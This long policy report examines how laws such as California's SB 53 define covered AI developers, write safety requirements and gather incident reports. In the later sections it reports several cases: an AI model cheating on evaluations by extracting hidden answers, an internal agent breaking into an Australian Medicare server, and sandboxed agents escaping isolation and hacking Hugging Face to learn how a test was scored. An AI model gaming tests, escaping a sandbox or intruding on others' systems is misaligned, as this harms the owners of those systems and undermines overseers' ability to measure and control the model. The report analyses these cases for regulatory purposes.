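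Revenue is a weak proxy for danger. A startup with $3 billion from investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model without having to write a safety framework, although the $1 billion spending threshold would cover it. The law also classifies fast-growing developers as "large" only after a delay. If a developer's revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, the developer would not count as "large" until January 2028.

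A company might split itself up to stay below a threshold. SB 53 counts affiliates for this reason, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such maneuvers to be obvious when so few companies are at the frontier. They are more worried that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers far behind the leaders, whom a company-level threshold would miss. They admit they have no very good answer to this.

Five invented cases show how differently the boundaries can fall:

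| Case | Above 10^26 FLOP | Dangerous in tests | High-stakes use | AI research above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer with a dangerous model | Covered | Covered | Only its customers covered | Covered |
| Small developer with a dangerous model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Missed | Covered, if tested well | Missed | Missed |
| Rich company with a large but mediocre model | Wrongly caught | Not covered | Not covered | Wrongly caught |
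| Hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model | Missed | Missed, unless someone tests it | Missed | Missed |
| Company that advertises a job online | Not covered | Not covered | Wrongly caught | Not covered |

### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

The Institute for Law & AI's article uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule fails because its proxy does not serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would collect them by finishing the course. Instead, the AI drove in circles, repeatedly picking up the same bonuses while crashing into other boats.

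The article's closest parallel to compute thresholds is the American export control on supercomputers, which was meant to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the rule began to block American companies from selling machines that foreign buyers could get elsewhere. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure.

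By then the number hardly mattered, because engineers in the late 1990s had learned to link many cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could get around the rule by buying enough small machines, but the government kept this measure until 2006.

The officials had a clear purpose and revised their threshold six times, but the speed of a single machine no longer showed what a buyer could do. Compute thresholds could fail in a similar way if developers run hundreds of small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is less dangerous than one large model just because each part took less computation to train.

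### How fast a compute line decays

Better training methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

years = log 10 ÷ log *r*.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. At a factor of 6, that takes about 1.3 years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would therefore drop below California's threshold almost immediately and below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after one to two years. The EU's lower threshold keeps covering that capability for longer, but it also covers more models. In April 2025 it covered about 30, compared with 2 at the higher threshold.

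Both rates are very uncertain. The lower one is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites. Ho and others studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a tenfold fall could take anywhere from 15 months to 4 years.

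The higher rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. The paper used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much extra computation raises capability when the training recipe stays the same, then attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. The three families gave central estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. At 1 the line would never decay, and at 50 it would decay by a factor of ten in seven months.

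Other estimates are higher still. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be 60×, based on the models that have reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This measure may be more relevant to a regulator, since even one dangerous model trained with little compute could fall below a rule's threshold.

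The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains up to 2023 came from two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, capabilities would reach small developers more slowly than the averages imply.

Frontier training runs are growing as well, by about 5 times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A compute threshold set at the frontier would be ten times below it after 1.4 years. Legislators would need to raise the threshold to follow the most advanced models, whose risks nobody knows yet, but lower it to keep covering a known danger, such as help with biological weapons. SB 53's findings support following the frontier without burdening smaller companies, but say that models behind the frontier may one day need another law.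 *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that lowering the threshold cannot work forever, because a compute rule would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A threshold based on training compute may not pick out the more capable model, even within one company. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap of about a year of progress at the frontier. A threshold between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5. Epoch AI expected this to be an exception that GPT-6 would probably not repeat.

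As of October 2026, there appeared to be no public estimates of training compute for that year's closed frontier models. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm whether such a model is above or below a compute threshold, and they have to rely on the developer's own count.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, open models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year. A rule that covers only the leading developers may therefore control access to a new capability for only months.

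Modifying a model also takes little computation. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained on 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, or under a thousandth of California's 10^26 threshold. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuned versions of covered models, according to a California Assembly analysis, but most modifications would have fallen far below that too. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 FLOP, which appears to exclude a person who only adapts a downloaded model.

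Extending the definition to everyone who modifies a model would cover thousands of harmless projects. It would do little to stop people who remove safeguards to cause harm, since they are unlikely to comply with a requirement to file a safety framework. Legislators can regulate the original developer before release, but only if the model is already above the rule's threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include most open models would burden universities and startups, many of which depend on those models.

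Ball and Ramakrishnan consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, in case dangerous capabilities become widespread. They warn that such limits would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about protecting potential targets, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Such protection would help whether or not a rule covers the attacker's model.

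### Compute as a first filter

The best case for compute thresholds is the modest one made in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which considers them most useful as an initial measure for picking out models that need closer evaluation. Suppose that developers release 1,000 general-purpose models a year, that 10 are dangerous, and that a thorough evaluation costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If a compute threshold picks out 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, testing costs $40 million and misses one dangerous model. If the threshold later picks out 150 models but only 5 of the 10 dangerous ones, testing costs $150 million and misses five.

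A filter also needs a way to cover the models it misses. The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. This keeps most of the simplicity of a compute threshold, but someone still has to notice the model.

If models well below the threshold regularly match the benchmark scores of models above it, the threshold no longer separates them. Several models just below the threshold would suggest that developers are avoiding it, and a growing list of covered models that nobody considers dangerous would suggest that it is too low. A regulator could also watch for sudden changes in the pace of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but when the pace had not changed, it still raised an alarm 38 percent of the time on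 average. An alarm alone can justify a closer look, but not a new threshold.

The clearest sign that a rule's threshold has failed would be a serious incident involving a model the rule does not cover. California's SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below its compute threshold but does not require it, so the state could be slow to learn of them. Its Department of Technology must begin yearly reviews of the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Outsiders cannot currently verify whether a closed model exceeds the compute threshold.

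## Writing a safety requirement that can be enforced

Once a rule covers a developer, it has to state what the developer must do. The sentence "the model must not greatly help a novice make a biological weapon" would be close to useless as a legal requirement, though few people would object to it. It leaves open how much help is too much, who counts as a novice, and how anyone would find out before a novice had succeeded. A developer that fully shared the aim could claim in good faith to have met the requirement, and an inspector would struggle to show otherwise.

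### Four ways to write one requirement

Suppose a landlord wants tenants to be able to sleep. A bright-line rule would ban drumming after 10 p.m. An open-ended duty would forbid tenants to disturb each other unreasonably. A performance target would cap the noise in the neighbor's bedroom at 35 decibels. A process duty would require the drummer to work out who might hear the drums, write a plan to keep the noise down, and follow it.

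Lawyers call the first two a rule and a standard. Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterward, when a judge decides what was reasonable. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because the judge and everyone who has to obey one must work out what it means. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out in advance what it requires.

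A hypothetical example shows how this trade-off might look for frontier AI. Suppose a detailed rule costs a regulator $10 million to write, while working out what "reasonable care" means costs a developer $1 million per model. Six developers that each release three models a year would together spend $18 million a year under the open-ended duty, so the rule is cheaper if it lasts a year. If the technology changes so fast that the regulator must rewrite the rule every six months, the rule costs $20 million a year and the open-ended duty becomes cheaper.

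In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify requirements by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator intervenes. The regulator can prescribe how the company acts, such as which equipment it uses, or set the result it must achieve. It can also intervene at the planning stage by requiring the company to identify its own hazards and write its own procedures for controlling them. They call this third approach management-based regulation, and it is the process duty in the drumming example.

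The aim about biological weapons could take any of the four forms:

| Form | The aim rewritten | What an inspector could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | Do not offer the model without a filter that blocks requests for help with any agent on the government's list | Whether the filter was running and blocked a sample of requests, but nothing about unlisted agents or requests that look harmless |
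| Open-ended duty | Take reasonable care that the model does not give a novice substantial help | Very little in advance; after an incident, a court could compare the developer's precautions with those of its rivals |
| Performance target | Novices using the model must not succeed at set laboratory tasks more than 1.5 times as often as novices with only the internet | A breach or compliance, if a trial is large enough to show either |
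| Process duty | Before release, assess how much the model could help a novice, write down the safeguards, and follow them | A missing, late or ignored step, but not easily a poor assessment |

The bright-line rule is the easiest to enforce but matches the aim least closely. The open-ended duty matches the aim almost word for word, but a developer may not learn what it required until a case goes to court.

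### Testing a numerical limit

The performance target looks the most attractive in theory because it addresses the help itself and lets the developer choose the safeguards. The limit of 1.5 is invented, but a large experiment shows what might happen if an inspector tried to apply it.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well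 as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, but with only nine successes in total, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

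Because the limit of 1.5 lies inside both intervals, a regulator who had to prove that the models broke the limit would fail, and so would a developer who had to prove that the models met it. The outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof, which the limit does not specify.

A trial would have to be much bigger to help. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, a standard calculation gives about 1,100 people per group for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a model that multiplies the success rate by 1.5 from one that gives no help. Distinguishing a multiple of 1.4 from 1.5 would take tens of thousands per group. The models would also have changed by the time the results arrived, as happened in this trial when GPT-5 came out six weeks after it began.

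The burden of proof also affects how well developers test. If the regulator has to prove a breach, a developer does best with a small, noisy trial that can never show one. A developer that has to show that the whole interval lies below the limit has a reason to pay for a large trial. A legislature could set such a limit at 3, which the pooled estimate would meet, but the law would then allow a model that more than doubled a novice's chances.

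The choice of test can matter more than the choice of limit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems and found them 4.16 times as accurate with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The ratio of those percentages is closer to 3.5, and 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, so a law would have to specify which ratio it means. Both exceed a limit of 1.5, but on one of the benchmarks, which asked for long answers about virology, novices with AI scored no better than those without.

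The laboratory trial is closer to the danger that legislators care about, because a weapon maker has to handle real cells. But its results are not all reassuring, since more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. Hong and colleagues warn that their result should not be treated as a worst-case estimate. They also note that experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful. Legislators will still have to decide how much uplift is too much, even if statisticians measure it more precisely.

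### How the scoring changes the result

Tests of software skills are cheaper and faster than laboratory trials because nobody has to learn to grow cells, but a model can cheat on them, which makes its skill harder to measure. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

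METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure and covered if it counted as success. If testers excluded attempts that involved cheating, Sol's estimate would be above 50 hours, but the interval around it would extend below 50. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the aim is to measure honest work. But under a safety law, a model that breaks into hidden files would seem less capable and might escape the safeguards because of behavior that regulators worry about.

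Developers face the same uncertainty when they apply the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, which are mostly defined in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets its High level in biology at "meaningful" help to a novice in creating a known threat, and Hong and colleagues found no consensus on that word. METR judged that Sol was below the framework's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It could not base this judgment on the time horizon, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Experts can reasonably reach a view this way, but a developer could easily dispute it in court.

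OpenAI dealt with uncertainty differently in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level on September 1. A developer that tightens its controls because it cannot rule out a danger has put the burden of proof on itself. Legislators could do the same by requiring safeguards until a developer shows that they are unnecessary. But as models become too capable for the tests to measure, developers will be able to rule out fewer dangers, and such a law may cover harmless models along with dangerous ones.

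### When a minimum standard lowers safety

Even a safety requirement that everyone can measure may have the wrong effect if it is too weak and applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for customers, for example as a medical assistant. The developer first decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance. The specialist then adds its own investment, and the two share the revenue.

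In the basic example, each unit of safety or performance brings in revenue of 1, which two companies split equally. A contribution costs the square of its size, so 0.25 costs 0.0625 and 0.5 costs 0.25. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half the revenue, so each stops at 0.25, where the cost of adding a little more would equal its share of the extra revenue. Together they reach a safety level of 0.5 without any rule.

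Now suppose a law requires the specialist's final product to have a safety level of at least 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.4 regardless of what the developer contributes. If the developer contributes 0.25 as before, it earns 0.25 from safety and pays 0.0625, leaving 0.1875. If it contributes nothing, the specialist has to provide the full 0.4, and the developer earns 0.2 at no cost. The developer therefore contributes nothing, and the law lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

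Their formulas give these results for different minimum standards, with payoffs that include performance:

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.4, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 0.4, for the developer only | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
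| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In this example, a standard that applies only to the specialist lowers safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower standard changes nothing, and one slightly above 0.5 raises safety but leaves the specialist worse off. A standard of 0.4 raises safety when it applies to the developer, who cannot leave the work to someone else.

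The strong standard for both companies doubles safety and leaves both better off. A promise could not have achieved this, because once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, and the developer knows this in advance. The two-firm game has the same problem, and a binding rule solves it in the same way.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with this type of cost, some weak standards always backfire if both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a standard. Letting the companies renegotiate how they share the revenue did not prevent this. The result is a reason to be careful with use-based laws that put most duties on the businesses that deploy AI.

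This result applies less to biological weapons, because the model assumes that customers pay for safety. They may pay for a medical assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but they are unlikely to pay for one that is less useful to a terrorist. If that kind of safety earns nothing, neither company invests in it without a law, so there is no voluntary investment for a weak standard to undermine. The gain to both companies also disappears, so developers would have less reason to welcome a strong standard.

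### Scores that a provider can game

A company can sometimes pass a test by combining models that each fail it. Suppose a law requires a service to refuse at least 80 percent of dangerous requests in each of two fields, biology and hacking. Model A refuses 98 percent in biology but only 70 percent in hacking, and Model B does the reverse, so both fail. If the provider sends each request to one of the two at random, the service refuses 84 percent in each field and passes, although neither model has improved. A hacker who gets a refusal can ask again and will soon reach Model A.

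Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, worked out when this trick is possible. They consider a regulator who sees only a service's outputs and designs licenses so that a provider with a failing model expects to lose its entry fee, while one with a compliant model expects a profit. Such a scheme can keep out every failing provider and keep in every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. (There is a further technical condition about cases exactly on the boundary.)

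Requirements based on averages pass this check. If the law in the example had required an average refusal rate of 90 percent across the two fields, both models would have failed with averages of 84 percent, and so would any mixture of them. Checklists of separate tests generally fail the check, as do scores based on the group for which a model works worst and some measures of fairness between groups. But these are natural ways to write a safety requirement, because legislators rarely want strong protection against biological weapons to make up for weak protection against hacking.

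In a simulation, Singh and colleagues had a provider mix three prohibited patterns of results in equal parts. The provider got a license when the regulator compared the mixture with each prohibited pattern separately. When the regulator instead tested it against all possible mixtures of the three, the license became unprofitable and the provider stayed out.

Prohibiting all mixtures can also shut out an honest provider whose single model happens to produce the same results as a mixture. Regulators could instead replace the worst score with a weighted average that gives more weight to the group or danger that matters most. This removes the advantage of mixing models, but it lets a very good result for one group or danger hide a poor result for another. Regulators who can look inside a service have an easier option. They can see whether it sends requests to several models and test each one.

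### Who writes the detail

Somebody has to decide how many novices a trial needs, which tasks they attempt and how to score a model that cheats. If the legislature writes these details into the statute, the rules have the clearest democratic authority, and a developer cannot claim that officials exceeded their powers. But few legislators know how to design a laboratory trial, and correcting a mistake takes another vote.

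An agency can hire specialists and change its rules without new legislation. But it has to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they would regulate, and it depends on those companies for much of its information. A legislature can also leave the detail to a standards body, where committees of engineers write a technical standard for meeting the requirement. The engineers bring practical knowledge, but many of them work for the companies concerned, and agreement can take years, as the delayed standards for the EU AI Act show.

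A fourth option is supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body writes and enforces rules under a public agency. FINRA does this for American brokerage firms, under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar body for AI developers. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Safety researchers on loan from the developers would help write the audit rules, and industry funding would let the body pay market wages. The body could then require all members to let outside experts attack a model before release, so that no developer would fall behind competitors by being the only one to do it.

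The companies could capture the body and write lenient rules. Mark replies that every arrangement faces this risk, and that developers already influence policy through lobbying hidden from the public. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* is much less trusting of the industry. It criticizes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for preferring that AI companies define "reasonable boundaries" themselves, and points to the privacy violations and disinformation that followed twenty years of leaving online platforms alone.

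The record of online platforms does not rule out a FINRA for AI, because Schmidt's suggestion did not include a public supervisor with power over the rules. The small number of developers is a more specific problem. FINRA has thousands of member firms, none of them indispensable. A body for frontier AI might have six, and any of them could threaten to withhold its money or its experts. Independent directors would need a majority, and the supervising agency would need enough expertise of its own to recognize a bad rule.

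### The case for process duties

A process duty goes further and leaves much of the detail to each developer. The safety frameworks under California's SB 53 are an example, and other industries have used the same approach for decades.

American meat inspectors long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to analyze the hazards at every stage of processing. According to Coglianese and Lazer, a company must find the points where it can control each hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and plan what to do when something exceeds the limit. Regulators took a similar approach to chemical plants after the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people.

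Coglianese and Lazer conclude that process duties work best when companies differ and regulators cannot easily monitor results. These duties let the people who know most about a hazard decide how to control it, and they may find cheaper or better methods than an official would prescribe. Employees may also be more willing to follow rules their own company wrote.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI fits this description because AI systems vary too much and change too quickly for a regulator to fix the right design or a uniform test in advance. They note that a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating by zip code. Performance tests can still suit a narrow product, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can be tested like any other brake.

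Their point about variety is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general, because a handful of companies build similar models in similar ways. For frontier AI, the difficulty of measuring results matters more. Even a trial as large as that of Hong and colleagues did not show whether the models met a limit of 1.5, but an inspector could have checked in an afternoon whether a developer had run a trial.

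### The objection that they reward paperwork

A developer can also satisfy a process duty by producing a long document and doing little else. A careless company may avoid a fine by hiring consultants to write an excellent plan, while a careful one is fined for untidy records. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that "good management" is ambiguous, which makes it hard for an inspector to reject a plan that has all the right headings. A company that sets its own commitments can also make compliance easier by promising less.

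Evidence from environmental policy supports some of this skepticism. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash found that such strategies can produce good results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Their judgment carries extra weight because Coglianese is also one of the main advocates of process duties for AI.

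Food inspectors can guard against empty paperwork by taking samples, because a company that ships contaminated meat has broken the rules however good its plan was. AI regulators have no equally quick test for whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The lack of such a test makes process duties most tempting for frontier AI, but it also makes them hardest to check there.

Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying the process in more detail and attaching a consequence to the result. A law might require an outside laboratory to run a trial with at least 150 novices, on tasks chosen by the agency, before a developer releases a model more capable than its last. Unless the whole 95 percent interval for uplift lay below 3, the developer would have to keep its biology filters running and could not publish the weights. An inspector could prove a breach of any of these duties by counting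 participants, checking dates and sending test requests to the filter. The limit of 3 would still be a political choice, and the trial could still underestimate the danger, but a developer would no longer benefit from a trial too small to be conclusive.

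## Getting information from developers and checking compliance

A regulator first has to learn that a model exists, then obtain facts about it, and then test whether the developer's claims are true. For example, an inspector can count the participants in a safety trial only after learning that the developer has a model to test. Each step can fail even when nobody at the developer wants to hide anything.

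### Learning that a model exists

Regulators can easily learn about a model that is on sale, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and rivals look for its weaknesses. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, produces no such signs. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal models often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than released ones. Some comply with any request, because researchers find that useful, and some can edit the company's code or launch training runs. Outsiders may therefore know least about the models with the widest permissions.

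Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in regulating internal deployment. A regulator normally establishes its jurisdiction, then demands information, then judges compliance. But the facts that would establish jurisdiction here include how much computation went into a model and what the company uses it for, and the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has jurisdiction.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department request code, training data and model weights from any covered developer. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only once a model leaves the developer. Kwon and Casper note that a company could break the law with an internal model for years, and nobody would find out unless an employee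 spoke up or the company released the model.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register by filing a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew the statement every two years. California has no such register. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

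Identifying which companies to regulate is less circular than it sounds. If SB 53 covers only five to eight companies, as Brookings estimates, officials could identify most of them from news coverage. A rule based on research spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would let a regulator use company accounts to establish jurisdiction. Identifying models is harder, because a register can show that a company trains frontier AI without showing which models it is currently running internally or how capable they are.

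### What developers must report about internal use

California and New York go further than most jurisdictions on this point. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule", a rule also given on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. New York requires similar summaries.

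The office receives only the developer's conclusions. Kwon and Casper observe that neither law requires developers to submit the underlying test data or gives officials a way to check whether a summary is accurate. A developer can also summarize a test honestly even if the test itself was poor.

Developers must also describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally," but neither law defines "extensively." If 50 engineers try a new model for a month and 500 rely on it by the end of the next, one developer might honestly say that extensive use began in the first month, and another might say the second.

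Internal models also change without the version numbers that mark a public release. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, even though no single change was big enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria.

The EU's rules have a different gap. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering most internal models, because a developer that builds a model into a system for its own use counts as having put it on the market, but this reading is untested. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the detailed report on a model's capabilities and safeguards is due when the developer places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly receive a high-level description of its safety procedures.

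Legislators could define internal deployment by what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This matches the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on the developer for the facts. Legislators could instead set a threshold for how much computation a model uses after training, which is easier to verify but may not track danger. The choice between capability thresholds and compute thresholds involves a similar tradeoff.

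### The Medicare intrusion

Incident reporting is supposed to tell officials when something has gone wrong inside a company. Whether it does depends heavily on how an incident is defined, as an intrusion into an Australian government website shows.

On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence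 that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

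Suppose that the victim had been in California and that the model was large enough for SB 53 to cover it. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the Medicare case fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or injury | No. The agent entered a government server, and nobody was hurt |
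| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No. The harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if the agent also deceived OpenAI. Exploiting someone else's server is not enough |

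OpenAI would therefore probably have had no duty to report. If the intrusion had been reportable, SB 53's deadline of 15 days from discovery would have passed on August 27, two weeks before the email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on August 15. A company could have met either deadline without finishing its investigation, since SB 53 lets developers amend a report later.

Even a report filed on time would not have gone to Australia. Under SB 53, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments or the organization whose server the model broke into. SB 53 separately requires developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

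The deadline also starts only on discovery, too late to affect the longest delay. Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, another 29 days before it emailed, and nine more before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it, about 13 weeks in total. A 15-day limit would have shortened this by two weeks and a 72-hour limit by almost four, but neither would have made OpenAI look for the intrusion earlier. Such a deadline can even reward a developer for searching slowly, just as a capability threshold can penalize one for testing thoroughly.

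### The Hugging Face intrusion

A larger intrusion in July had already shown the limits of SB 53. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype it did not plan to release. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. They then combined other flaws with stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained information that could help them cheat on the test.

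METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. OpenAI described the attack's purpose somewhat differently, and outsiders could compare the two accounts only because OpenAI let METR investigate.

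Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In Australia, the victim noticed nothing until the developer wrote to it. Victims can provide valuable information that developers do not control, but a regulator cannot count on them to do so.

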